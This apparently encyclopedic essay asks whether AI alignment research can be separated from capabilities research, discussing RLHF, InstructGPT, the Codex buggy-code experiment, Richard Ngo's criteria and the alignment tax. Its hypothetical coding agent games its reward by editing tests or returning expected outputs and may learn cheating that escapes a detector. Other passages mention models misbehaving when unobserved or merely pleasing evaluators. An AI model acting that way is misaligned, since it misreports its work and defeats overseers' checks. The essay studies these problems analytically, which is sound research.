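# Whether alignment research and capabilities research can be cleanly separated

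## What alignment and capabilities mean, and how a language model is trained

Alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems pursue what the people who build or use them intend. Capabilities research tries to make the systems able to do more, such as solve harder problems, write longer programs, or work for longer without help. Many people who worry about advanced AI want alignment research to keep up with capabilities research, and they choose careers and give money accordingly. But the best-known product of alignment research, a training method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), also turned awkward text predictors into assistants that companies could sell. Researchers have argued ever since about whether the two kinds of research can be separated cleanly, or at all.

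Capabilities and alignment are properties of AI systems, and the two kinds of research are named after them. A system's capabilities are what it can do, whatever its aim. Its alignment is how far it pursues what its developers or users intend. A locksmith has the same skill whether he works for a homeowner or a burglar, but he uses it to serve different people's purposes.

Whether greater skill counts as better alignment depends on what "pursues" means. If alignment means achieving what the programmer intended, a chess program intended to win becomes better aligned whenever it gets better at chess. A narrower definition, common among alignment researchers, asks only what the system is trying to do. Under that definition, an assistant who tries hard to carry out an instruction but misreads it is still aligned. Teaching him more facts makes him a better assistant without making him more aligned.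 Other definitions are wider. In *AI alignment topics*, a note on research he hoped to fund, Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who developed RLHF, once described alignment as building systems that "robustly advance human interests". A system could fail that test through ignorance as easily as through bad aims.

The narrow definition is hard to apply because nobody knows how to determine what a language model is trying to do, or whether "trying" applies to it. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the paper in which OpenAI introduced its programming model Codex, replaces intention with conditions that an experimenter can check. A model is misaligned if it outputs B when the user would prefer A, even though it can produce A and can distinguish situations where the user wants A from those where the user wants B. A model counts as capable even if it needs a better prompt,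 or further training on a small amount of data, to show the behaviour. A model that fails because it lacks the ability is incompetent rather than misaligned.

OpenAI's researchers then tested Codex on 158 short programming tasks. For 30 of the tasks, they wrote a solution with a subtle bug, such as a count that is off by one. They put three worked examples before each new task, with correct solutions in one condition and subtly buggy ones in another. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, and the gap was larger for larger models. Explicitly telling it to write correct code, even if the earlier code contained bugs, helped only a little. Codex was capable but misaligned in the paper's sense, because it wrote worse code than the other condition showed it could.

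One weakness in the inference is that the researchers assumed Codex could easily learn to recognise the instruction, but did not train it to do so. The buggy examples might also have worsened the model's output just by being unfamiliar, though the researchers judged this unlikely because public code is full of such bugs. Some alignment researchers raised a different objection, that a model trained to continue text is doing exactly what its training rewarded when it continues bad code with more bad code. The usual answer is that the same is true of any system with the wrong training objective, and the user still ends up with a broken program.

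### From text prediction to an assistant

Codex behaves as it does because of how developers make language models. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict text. The developer feeds it an enormous amount of writing, much of it from the web, and adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that it gives a higher probability to the word or piece of a word that comes next. To predict French well, a model has to learn a good deal of French, and the same is true of physics and programming. Nearly all of the model's ability and nearly all of the expense come from this stage. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the later stages of training InstructGPT, a version of the text predictor GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, used less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining.

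A model that only predicts text is hard to use, because a request is just more text to continue. When OpenAI prompted GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, the model responded with a list of similar prompts, asking for explanations of the theory of gravity, relativity and the big bang. This is a sensible continuation, since the original prompt could well come from a list of exercises. The model may still have the knowledge to answer, and a practised user can get at it, for instance by showing GPT-3 a few questions with their answers before asking a new one. In the InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) called the prediction objective itself "misaligned", because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

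Supervised fine-tuning comes next. People write good answers to sample requests, and the developer continues training the model on those examples. The model is still learning to predict text, but the text now consists of requests followed by answers, so it mostly gains the habit of answering requests. Researchers call this instruction tuning when the purpose is to teach a text predictor to carry out requests in general. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used roughly 13,000 prompts, some from the contractors and some from customers who had tried earlier models through OpenAI's programming interface. The weakness of this stage is that people have to write every example, and the model learns to imitate them, including their faults.

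In the third stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and receives a score for each, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. RLHF derives the scores from human judgements. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt. A second model, the reward model, learned from rankings on about 33,000 prompts to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. The language model was then trained on 31,000 prompts using those predictions as scores, so people didn't have to score each answer.

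*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) explains that this method is appealing because people find it easier to recognise good behaviour than to demonstrate it. A model can therefore, in principle, learn to give better answers than any contractor wrote. It can also learn to give answers that only look better, because the reward model has learned what evaluators approve of, and evaluators make mistakes.

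In reinforcement learning, the score doesn't have to come from people. Developers now also train models on mathematics and coding problems whose answers a computer can check, for example by running tests. The same method pushes a model toward whatever the score measures, whether that is politeness, honesty or skill at algebra.

The smallest InstructGPT model comes closest in this literature to being an aligned but weak system. It had 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, and so far less room for knowledge and skill, but it did more of what people asked, and the contractors preferred its answers. It was aligned only by comparison, since Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT models still made up facts and failed to notice false premises in questions. For much weaker systems, the word "aligned" loses its meaning, because a program that cannot parse a request can neither follow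 nor disregard it.

OpenAI wrote that the later stages of training "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out through prompting alone. If capability means latent ability, as in the Codex definition, InstructGPT became much more aligned but very little more capable. But a customer who had never managed to get a usable summary out of GPT-3 could reasonably say that the new model could do something the old one could not. People who disagree about whether RLHF was capabilities research sometimes disagree only about which sense of capability to use. The latent sense better describes what training does inside a model, but the customer's sense is closer to what decides sales and investment, so both are needed.

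### How products became "aligned"

The researchers who first used the phrase "the alignment problem" mostly meant a problem with powerful systems that did not exist yet. OpenAI's publications of 2021 and 2022 applied the word "aligned" to models that customers were already using or soon would be. In the Codex paper, the word still described a fault: the model was "not aligned with the user's intentions". OpenAI's researchers saw this as an early, measurable case of a problem they expected to become more dangerous in stronger models, and they hoped that measuring alignment would become standard practice. According to OpenAI's web page *Evaluating large language models trained on code* (2021), a separate production version of Codex was meanwhile running inside GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code to programmers.

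Six months later, OpenAI was using the word as praise. On 27 January 2022 it announced that it had made its models "safer, more helpful, and more aligned", and that the InstructGPT models were now the default for customers of its programming interface. It said this was the first time its alignment research had gone into its product. OpenAI also conceded that the models were "far from fully aligned or fully safe", and Ouyang and colleagues specified that their procedure fitted GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly the contractors and the researchers themselves, and not to human values in any wider sense. Such qualifications are easily lost in retelling. On the day of the announcement, Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, told readers of Fortune that the company was claiming significant progress on the problem as a whole.

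Some alignment researchers complained about the usage at the time because they thought it would predictably cause confusion. A model can become far more obliging without anyone having learned how to give a powerful system the right aims. Some went further and claimed that the newer models were as unaligned as the old ones and only better at modeling the people who judged them. Christiano worried that if companies present extremely cautious and inoffensive chatbots as the great successes of alignment, people whom those chatbots annoy may turn against alignment itself. Stephen Casper, replying to him, accepted this but objected to any sharp separation between work on existential risk and work on existing systems.

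The complaint about confusion seems right. "More aligned" in the 2022 announcement means that a model follows instructions more often, invents facts less often and is somewhat less toxic. These are real improvements in doing what users want, but they are weak evidence about what a much more capable system would do when its evaluators could no longer check its work.

### Describing a system and classifying research

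A test like the one on Codex can provide evidence for or against the claim that a model is capable or aligned. Research is harder to classify as alignment or capabilities, because its aim, method and effects may fit different categories. InstructGPT was a project of OpenAI's alignment team, and its stated aim was to make models act on their users' intentions. Its method, reinforcement learning against a learned score, is general, and its effects included a better commercial product. Casper and colleagues made a related distinction when they called for scrutiny of how RLHF as an alignment strategy relates to RLHF as an engineering tool.

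Aim and effect can differ in other ways. A laboratory may train a larger model than any before it in order to study how such models go wrong. Its aim is alignment, but the immediate result is a more capable model. An engineer who designs faster chips may have no interest in alignment, yet a model trained on those chips may misunderstand fewer requests. Someone who studies the inner workings of neural networks out of curiosity is pursuing neither alignment nor capabilities, but her findings may help both. Researchers have proposed several rules for separating the two, based on aim, method or effect.

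In his funding note, Christiano asked for differential progress, by which he meant work that advances alignment more than it advances AI in general. Both effects have to be measured against what would have happened without the work, since a discovery that someone else was about to publish changes little. A capabilities externality is a gain in capabilities that safety research causes as a side effect. The word "externality" comes from economics, where it means an effect of an activity on people who took no part in it.

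A project can have a large externality and still count as differential progress. Suppose that without the project, developers would build some dangerous kind of system at the start of 2032, and researchers would learn to control it at the start of 2034. With the project, researchers learn to control it at the start of 2031, but as a side effect, developers build it in the middle of that year. The externality is six months, yet the control method now arrives half a year before the system instead of two years after it. In reality, nobody can observe what the dates would have been without the project, so arguments about differential progress often depend on guesses about what other researchers would have done.

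The claim that alignment is falling behind is also a comparison, since it means that alignment is improving too slowly relative to capabilities. Testing it requires separate measures of the two that could, at least in principle, diverge. The preference scores from InstructGPT do not meet this requirement. A contractor may prefer an answer because it does what the prompt asked, or because it is correct and well written, and the score does not distinguish these reasons. Anyone who used this score to measure both alignment and capabilities would never find alignment falling behind, whatever the models were like.

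The Codex experiment comes closer because it yields two numbers. The rate of correct programs after clean examples indicates what the model can do, and the drop in that rate after buggy examples indicates how far it falls short. Larger models wrote more correct programs after clean examples but also showed a larger drop after buggy ones, and OpenAI's researchers expected the trend to continue with further scaling. This is a small, fairly clean case of alignment falling behind capabilities, though it covers only one kind of failure, in models that had not yet learned to follow instructions. The two numbers are also not independent, because the drop cannot be larger than the success rate after clean examples. A model that solves almost nothing can show almost no drop, so greater ability alone can be expected to widen the gap somewhat.

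## Proposed ways to draw the line between the two kinds of research

The Codex experiment measured a finished model, but a funder or a student choosing a career has to judge research before there is anything to measure. Researchers have proposed criteria for doing so, based on the researcher's aim, the effect of the work, the kind of behaviour it studies, and whether the resulting method would still work on an AI far more capable than people. Much of the discussion took place in *Defining alignment research*, a forum post by the alignment researcher Richard Ngo (2024), and in the comments beneath it. Ngo called the concept of alignment research "fairly confused" and offered a replacement.

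### The researcher's aim

One commenter under the post preferred a simpler definition, in which alignment research has goals that "are primarily about how to make AIs aligned" and capabilities research has goals that are primarily about making AIs more capable. The commenter wanted a definition for giving advice to people who think every day about how to design the training run that will produce human-level AI. The advice was to suppose instead that colleagues succeed and apply the standard alignment techniques, and to ask whether the result would be aligned and how to improve the odds. The commenter cared much less about which branch of alignment research people then chose.

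The best argument for classifying research by intent is that researchers can apply the criterion to their own work. A researcher usually knows what she is trying to do and will say so if asked, but she has little idea what her work will lead to in ten years. Some alignment researchers make a similar distinction. They ask colleagues to stop advancing the frontier of capabilities directly and on purpose, but accept that plenty of alignment work may advance it as a by-product.

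Ngo replied that people should judge the research rather than the motives behind it. His main example was Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Ngo thinks Olah has done more for alignment than almost anyone. Under the aim criterion, someone could read all of Olah's interpretability papers and still not know whether he is an alignment researcher. Ngo had talked to Olah and was confident that he cares about alignment, but could not say whether curiosity about neural networks made up 10% or 90% of his motivation, and doubted that the ratio meant anything. Ngo also guessed that some of the people who train ever larger models at the AI company Anthropic do it to help alignment research, so the aim criterion would have to count their work as alignment research too.

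The commenter was willing to call curiosity-driven work basic science. This is consistent, but the definition may then exclude some of the most useful work. Ngo thought the practical consequences would be worse. If funders chose projects by motive, grants would go to people who professed the right concerns, and the field would tend to pass over those who just find neural networks fascinating. He believes such people make many of the great breakthroughs, and cited Darwin and Newton as examples.

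Another participant would rather see an interpretability team hire someone who cares about making AI go well. This participant considered Olah's work close to irrelevant to alignment, and thought his motivation explained why. Even so, the participant had judged the work itself and used motive only to explain the result. When asked whether the motivation was also evidence, the participant said no, and that the judgement came from a detailed view of the alignment problem.

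The original commenter eventually agreed that grantmakers should ask whether a proposal seems useful for alignment, whatever its author intends. This concession removes most of the disagreement, because Ngo's strongest objections concern judging other people. TW123, a pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, suspects that arguments about the two labels are often really about whether someone is a good person for doing the research. Motives matter to that question, but much less to what happens after publication, when anyone can use the result.

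Researchers who define alignment research by its aim also describe that aim differently. One counts only research into making models aligned, such as keeping them from deliberately harming people. This definition includes the theorists at the Alignment Research Center but excludes METR, which tests what AI models can do, and Redwood Research, which works on countermeasures against models that misbehave. Another counts any AI research meant to make it possible to do ambitious things safely with sufficiently capable AI, including Olah's work on interpretability.

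### The effect of the work

Most people who worry about advanced AI care about a researcher's aims because of what the research may lead to, so they might prefer to classify research by its effects. Work would then be alignment research to the extent that people can use it to make AI systems more aligned, and capabilities research to the extent that they can use it to make them more capable. A project could rank high on both. Ngo calls this approach tempting but raises three objections.

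The effects of research are hard to predict. Early physicists studying the motions of the stars found laws that also govern objects on Earth, and Darwin found principles for all life by studying barnacles and finches. Ngo expects breakthroughs in understanding neural networks to be useful in many directions too, and he gives examples from alignment research. RLHF made language models more obedient, but also better at carrying out tasks coherently. Scalable oversight, which seeks ways to judge AI work that people cannot easily check unaided, can catch misbehaviour but will probably also help developers produce better training data. Interpretability can help people inspect a model's reasoning, and can also let them get more capable behaviour from it by altering its internal activity.

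Another case is work on eliciting latent knowledge, which means extracting information that a model has learned but does not include in its output. Ngo thinks such methods could give people access to what AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, has learned about protein folding. His last case is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which kept its mathematical work on goal-directed reasoning secret partly because it thought the work might advance capabilities.

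Ngo presents a gain as already achieved only in the RLHF example. The others are mostly forecasts, which show how easily one can imagine a second use for a good idea but not that the use has had any effect. Historians can later check whether developers used a method and what they gained, so the objection mainly counts against classifying research in advance, which is when funders and researchers need to classify it.

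Ngo next objects that alignment researchers disagree about which effects are good. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI who considers alignment extremely difficult, thinks most existing research is useless or harmful. Christiano has defended research on RLHF and on agents built from language models. But two people can classify RLHF the same way, agreeing that it made models both more obedient and more capable, and still disagree about whether the world gained from it. The objection does apply when the disagreement is about alignment itself. Someone who expects the obedience to disappear in more powerful systems can say that RLHF advanced capabilities without helping to solve the alignment problem.

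Finally, Ngo argues that most machine learning research should count as neither kind, at least for people concerned about AI with general, human-level abilities. A team that trains a model to spot faults in photographs of circuit boards improves performance in one narrow area, and its methods are unlikely to make other systems more capable. Ngo calls this applications research. The effect criterion can accommodate this category by rating such work low on both counts. But the category matters to the claim that alignment is falling behind, which people often support by comparing the number of alignment researchers with the number of everyone else in AI. Ngo considers some of these ratios very misleading.

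"Capabilities" can also be defined so broadly that no line is possible. In the forum discussion *Alignment and capabilities*, one commenter considers defining it as anything that makes an AI more useful or desirable to a person or company. Alignment research would then be a very small part of capabilities research, so it would make little sense to ask which of the two is ahead.

Some researchers would replace the two labels with a list of a project's effects on each risk. Scalable oversight, for example, gives AI systems more accurate feedback, which lowers the risk that they learn the wrong objectives. It also makes the systems easier to sell, which may bring forward misuse and arms races. Such a list is more informative than either label, but readers still have to decide how the risks compare. Others have tried to measure the overlap by testing statistically whether safety scores rise with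 general ability across many models.

### Worst cases and the inside of the model

Ngo thinks nobody can reliably sort research by its impact, so he looks for traits visible in the work itself. One is a focus on worst-case behaviour. Most machine learning research tries to improve how models do on average, whereas alignment researchers are mainly interested in the worst things a model might do, which may happen very rarely, and mostly when the model expects nobody to notice.

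Ngo compares this with computer security. Ideally, engineers would design secure programs from the start, so most software engineering would also be security work. In practice, security takes different skills, and companies rarely achieve it unless it is a main priority for some team. Similarly, a capabilities team with high principles might prevent rare disasters, but it would be under constant pressure to improve average performance even if the worst case became worse. Rare misbehaviour is also hard to study. Testers find only the misbehaviour they are skilled enough to provoke, and nobody yet knows how to state and prove mathematically that a large model will never misbehave.

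The other trait is a scientific approach, especially an interest in cognition over behaviour. Ngo takes this contrast from the history of psychology. In the mid-twentieth century, behaviourists held that scientists could not study inner mental states and should describe patterns of behaviour instead. The linguist Noam Chomsky objected that learned responses to stimuli could not explain how people handle an enormous range of new sentences, and psychologists later returned to studying cognition. Ngo thinks most machine learning researchers today resemble the behaviourists. This approach works for narrow systems but less well for a model that acts consistently across many tasks, because people then have to predict how it will behave in situations where nobody has observed it.

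He does not count all science of deep learning. Research on optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training, will in his view mostly help people design better optimisers. He combines the two traits in a grid and gives an example for each cell:

| | Average case | Pessimistic case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Scaling | RLHF | Adversarial robustness |
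| Science of behaviour | Optimisation science | Scalable oversight | AI control |
| Science of cognition | Concept-based interpretability | Mechanistic interpretability | Agent foundations |

Ngo treats research close to scaling, which means training larger models on more data, as capabilities research. He treats research close to agent foundations, the kind of theory that MIRI kept secret, as alignment research. Other work lies on a spectrum between these two extremes. It includes adversarial robustness, which means making models withstand inputs designed to fool them, and AI control, which means preventing a model from doing harm even if it is trying to. It also includes concept-based interpretability, which tries to find where a network represents particular ideas, and mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the network's computations.

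Ngo admits that the placement of each field is subjective. For instance, he put adversarial robustness under engineering because the best defences seem makeshift, although much of the research is rigorous science. After the exchange about aims, he agreed to add a note that a direction's feasibility matters as well as its place in the grid. Otherwise the grid would seem to imply that everyone should work on agent foundations, even people who see little hope of finishing it in time.

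More seriously, the grid does not track side effects. Agent foundations is the purest alignment research by Ngo's definition, but he also lists it as work that might advance capabilities. Commercial developers can have good reasons to study worst cases too. A driverless car company needs to know about the one turn in a million that ends in a crash, and it can sell more cars once it prevents that crash. So research placed near the alignment corner addresses the problem alignment researchers worry about, but it may still advance capabilities.

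A later review of *Defining alignment research* accepts that the overlap is unavoidable and defends the criteria on different grounds. It argues that robust research explaining underlying mechanisms helps both capabilities and alignment. Surface-level research is, in its view, the worse choice overall because it is often enough to advance capabilities but unlikely to be enough to solve alignment. This argument seems stronger than Ngo's own because it doesn't require a clean separation, only that alignment be harder than capabilities to achieve by trial and error.

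The reviewer would also replace "worst-case" with "robust", since "average" has no clear meaning until someone specifies which situations to average over. A fragile method is good enough if its users can tolerate failures and repair the system after each one, but they need a robust method if they can't tolerate even one. The reviewer also thinks that looking inside a model is not enough, because changing an internal setting and finding that performance goes up doesn't explain anything. The reviewer adds that research should look at people, who are often confused about what they want, and that it has to become mathematically precise at some stage.

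Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, draws a similar contrast based on what counts as good evidence. Mainstream AI researchers show that a system can do something, while alignment researchers have to show that it will not do certain things, even when someone pushes it to. A model that behaves well on 99.9% of tests may impress the first group, but the second needs to know about the remaining 0.1%. Navaie separates this difference, between showing presence and showing absence, from the one between average and worst cases. A study can look for hazardous behaviour but report only its average frequency, or improve a system's worst case but report only the successes. Neither distinction involves cognition, so someone could meet Navaie's standard without examining a model's internals.

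He compares this with aviation, where designers aim for a chance of catastrophic failure below one in a billion per flight hour. He does not propose that number for AI, because nobody has the accident records or the list of possible failures needed to calculate it. He also concedes that no finite set of tests can show that a general-purpose system is safe, since it might meet endlessly many situations. Researchers can therefore only partly show that failures are absent.

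Navaie also looked at ten published alignment papers, in a pilot for a larger study. The three papers on safety testing and the one on robustness reported worst-case or adversarial results, but the four on RLHF and the two on mechanistic interpretability did not. None of the ten cited an independent check of its central claim. The sample is very small, and Navaie coded it alone, but if the pattern holds, a strict worst-case test would exclude much of what the field now calls alignment research. Ngo's grid already puts RLHF and mechanistic interpretability in its middle column, and some of the published work may not even belong there.

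### The strict sense

Some researchers use "alignment" only for the original problem of aligning powerful future systems. They count only methods that would keep working once AI surpasses the most capable institutions, such as great universities and intelligence agencies, at every important task. They see a clear distinction between capabilities research, which has made rapid progress, and alignment research in this strict sense, which has made very little.

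This criterion addresses the danger directly, and it explains why someone might refuse to count RLHF as alignment research. As the essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues, current alignment techniques depend on human supervision, and people will not be able to supervise superhuman models reliably. A method can therefore make today's assistants much more obedient while contributing little or nothing to alignment in the strict sense.

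Nobody can apply the full test today, because no AI of the required kind exists. People can sometimes reject a method by showing that something it depends on would be missing, as with RLHF, but they cannot confirm a method in the same way. An experimenter might imitate the future gap between people and AI by having people who know no medicine supervise a model that knows a great deal about it. Success would be encouraging, but it would provide little evidence about whether a much more capable system would recognise the experiment or find strategies that no current model could carry out.

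The test is also unclear about which attempts count. If it includes only methods that would work, then a failed attempt was never alignment research, and the field may so far contain almost none. If it also includes serious attempts that fail, the criterion again depends on the researcher's aim, though it defines that aim more strictly. A method that passed could still advance capabilities. For example, a reliable way for people to judge work far beyond their own ability would pass the strict test, and every developer would want to use it to train stronger models.

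### One project under all four

Suppose a company trains an agent to write software and rewards it whenever its program passes a set of automated tests. The agent learns to earn the reward by editing the tests, or by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected outputs without solving the problem. A team collects examples of this cheating, trains a second model to detect it, and penalises the agent whenever that model flags cheating, after which the agent cheats less.

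If research is classified by the researcher's aim, two people on the same project can be doing different kinds of research. For example, two people might write a detector for reward exploitation together, one to learn how to stop AI systems from exploiting their rewards in general and the other to reduce customer complaints. The first is doing alignment research, and the second probably isn't.

The effect depends on why the agent cheated. If it could have solved the problems honestly, its latent ability is unchanged, but it now does more of what its users want. It has become more aligned, although a customer might reasonably call it more capable because more of its programs work. If it cheated only on problems it could not solve, it now fails openly. Its test score falls and its latent ability is again unchanged, but its users are better off because they know which programs to distrust. A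 larger effect may come later, because once cheating no longer corrupts the reward, the company can train the agent against its tests for longer. This may make the agent a much stronger programmer, though the team cannot know in advance how much stronger.

In Ngo's grid, the project as described is engineering aimed mostly at common failures, so it belongs toward the capabilities end. The same team could move toward the alignment end without changing the subject by searching for rare cases in which the agent cheats only when it expects no one to look, and studying what happens inside the agent when it cheats.

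The project fails the strict criterion because its detector recognises only kinds of cheating that people have already noticed, and an agent far more capable than people could invent others. The penalty might even encourage this, since cheating that escapes the detector still earns the full reward. The same project can therefore count as alignment research by its leader's aim, as both kinds by its effects, as closer to capabilities research in Ngo's grid, and as not alignment research under the strict criterion.

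### Where each criterion is useful

Only the aim criterion gives a fairly sharp line that people can use now, and only where one goal clearly dominates. It suits someone deciding what to work on, but it is a poor basis for decisions about grants or publication, because good intentions don't make a capabilities gain any smaller.

Funders and policymakers need to know a project's effect, which is a matter of degree and which they can estimate better for old work than for new. Ngo's two traits are whether a project investigates rare failures and whether it explains how a model works. These are also matters of degree, but a reviewer can assess them by reading a proposal, without knowing the author or predicting the project's effect over the next decade. The traits are most useful for choosing between projects that both claim to be about alignment. Ngo retreated from the distinction between alignment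 and capabilities research in 2026, but funders can still use the two traits to assess projects.

The strict criterion would draw a sharp line, but no one can currently apply it. For now, it is mainly useful for resisting overstatement, such as a company calling a polite chatbot aligned. It also changes what people mean when they say that alignment is falling behind. Under the strict criterion, almost all progress so far has been in capabilities, and better assistants do little to close the gap. If any improvement in doing what users want counts as alignment, there has been far more progress on it, much of it from the same work that made the models more capable.

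## What experiments show about RLHF, instruction tuning and reliability training

Researchers can test how much a training method improves alignment and how much it improves capabilities by measuring both before and after training. They have done this most often for RLHF, and the results depend heavily on details of the method.

### From rankings to a reward

To train InstructGPT's reward model, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. Four answers make six pairs and nine make 36, and each pair counts as one comparison. The reward model reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the score. Call the score of the answer the contractor preferred $r_w$ and the score of the other $r_l$. The model's estimate of the probability that a contractor would choose the first is

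$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_w - r_l)}}$$

and the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is $-\ln P$. Ouyang and colleagues averaged this loss over all the pairs from a prompt.

Suppose the reward model gives one summary of a news article a score of 2 and another a score of 1. It then assigns a probability of 0.73 to a contractor preferring the first summary. If she does prefer it, the loss is 0.31. If she prefers the second, which had a probability of only 0.27, the loss is 1.31. In that case training lowers the first score and raises the second, and the gradient on the scores is about 2.7 times as large as it would have been in the opposite direction if she had preferred the first. Adding 10 to both scores would change none of these results, because they depend only on the difference between the scores.

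A reward model cannot be much more consistent than the people it learns from. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. Its reward models were about 70% accurate at predicting the choices of contractors whose rankings were not in their training data.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the language model writes answers, and training raises the average value of

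$$r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer and $r$ is its score. The fraction compares the current model's probability of giving this answer with that of the starting model, which has had only supervised fine-tuning. The second term penalizes drift from the starting model. Without it, the language model can find strange answers that no contractor would like but that the reward model scores highly because it was not trained on anything similar.

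Ouyang and colleagues set $\beta$, the strength of the penalty, to 0.02. If each of the 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) in an answer is 10% more probable under the current model than under the starting one, the logarithm of the fraction is about 19 and the penalty is 0.38. Drifting this far is worthwhile only if it gains more than 0.38 points of reward. Contractors rated the answers poorly when $\beta$ was 0 and when it was 2.

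### What InstructGPT gained and lost

Contractors preferred answers from the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to answers from GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons. The figure fell to 71% when the researchers put carefully chosen examples before each request to GPT-3.

In the better-known comparison, contractors preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 without any fine-tuning. The result also held when GPT-3 was given examples in its prompt. The researchers scored both models by how often contractors preferred their answers to those of a third model, a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with supervised fine-tuning. Because this third model was only the baseline, it is a mistake to describe the result as a small RLHF model beating a large instruction-tuned one.

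The test prompts came mostly from customers already using early versions of InstructGPT, which could have favoured it. But the ranking stayed much the same on prompts customers had written for GPT-3, and when the outputs were judged by contractors who had produced none of the training data.

Ouyang and colleagues also compared RLHF with instruction tuning on public collections of language tasks. They fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two collections, FLAN and T0. These models did about as well as GPT-3 with good examples in its prompt, and contractors preferred InstructGPT to them in 78% and 79% of comparisons. The researchers attribute this to the public collections' emphasis on tasks a computer can mark, such as classifying a text or answering a factual question. Such tasks made up about 18% of what customers asked for, while 57% was open-ended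 writing and brainstorming. Instruction tuning thus made the model more useful mainly for the kinds of task it was trained on.

Contractors' ratings rose, but performance on several standard tests fell. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models when the prompt included worked examples. Each test has its own scale, so scores can't be compared across rows.

| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF alone | RLHF plus pretraining text |
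|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (passages that require counting or arithmetic) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| QuAC (a series of questions about a passage) | 45.4 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The last column shows the effect of continuing to train the model to predict pretraining text at each step while it learned to earn reward. This roughly doubled the training time, but contractors liked the answers about as much as before. When the researchers instead raised the drift penalty on the 1.3-billion-parameter model to 100 times its usual strength, scores on SQuADv2 and DROP still did not recover.

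Training on pretraining text alongside RLHF also restored less of the lost performance than the table suggests. Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP, the model trained with RLHF alone scored 13.1, and the model trained with both scored only 15.2.

### The effect of model size

Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic applied RLHF to models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Paid crowdworkers talked with a model and chose the more helpful of two replies at each turn. In separate conversations, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply.

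The researchers then averaged each model's accuracy on seven tests of knowledge, common sense and text completion. RLHF lowered the small models' scores. It raised the scores of the models with 13 and 52 billion parameters when they received only the question, and left their scores about the same when they also received worked examples. Bai and colleagues called the improvement an "alignment bonus".

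Size may be only part of the explanation. Nearly all the human comparisons involved replies from 52-billion-parameter models, so the reward model was trained on few replies like those a small model writes. The training may have suited the large models better for that reason alone.

InstructGPT was larger than any of these models, yet RLHF lowered its scores on the standard tests until its developers added pretraining text to the training. Both studies used HellaSwag, where RLHF alone lowered GPT-3's score but raised the scores of Anthropic's larger models. Anthropic did not first train its models on written demonstrations, and its drift penalty was a twentieth as strong as OpenAI's. A model's size therefore does not determine whether RLHF helps or harms it. The choice of tests matters too. InstructGPT's largest losses were on reading and translation tests that compare the model's words with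 a reference answer, so some of the loss may reflect a change in how it phrased its answers.

Bai and colleagues also ran their ordinary RLHF training on models already fine-tuned to write Python. Although the human feedback included hardly any code, the larger models improved modestly on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks graded by running the code, while the smaller ones got worse.

They then ran an experiment similar to the Codex one, with buggy code in the prompt. After RLHF, the models did no better on these prompts than the code models they started from. The training had made the models more helpful in conversation and slightly better at programming, but it hadn't corrected the fault that OpenAI's researchers had used as their example of misalignment.

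### Measuring the alignment tax

The alignment tax is the performance or money lost by making a system aligned. Researchers measure the performance loss by subtracting a model's average score on a set of tasks after alignment training from its average score before. On SQuADv2 with worked examples, RLHF alone lowered GPT-3's score by 17.8 points, while RLHF with pretraining text raised it by 0.2 points, a tax of −0.2.

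*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines the tax in the same way for reasoning tasks, except that it records any gain as zero. This is enough to show whether training did damage, but it hides the alignment bonus, which matters for judging whether alignment research also advances capabilities.

A given method's alignment tax varies with the tasks, how researchers prompt the model, and which model they compare it with. InstructGPT's final recipe had a tax of 1.9 points on DROP with worked examples in the prompt and 12.3 points without them. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), Lin and colleagues found that RLHF reduced performance in translation, reading comprehension and question answering. Merging models worked best of the remedies they tried, but it did not remove the tax entirely.

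Alignment methods can take effort to adopt and can reduce general capabilities. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes an attempt to limit both problems by adding synthetic text to the pretraining data, which needs no new algorithm. The effect on general capabilities appeared to be marginal.

Ouyang and colleagues worried about the alignment tax because a high one would give people a reason to use unaligned models that perform better. But the tax does not measure how much training improved alignment. A method that changes nothing has a tax of zero, so researchers have to report the alignment gain as well as the tax.

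### Added ability or easier access

Training can produce a negative tax either by giving the model an ability it lacked or by only making an ability it already had easier to use. OpenAI said InstructGPT's training did the latter.

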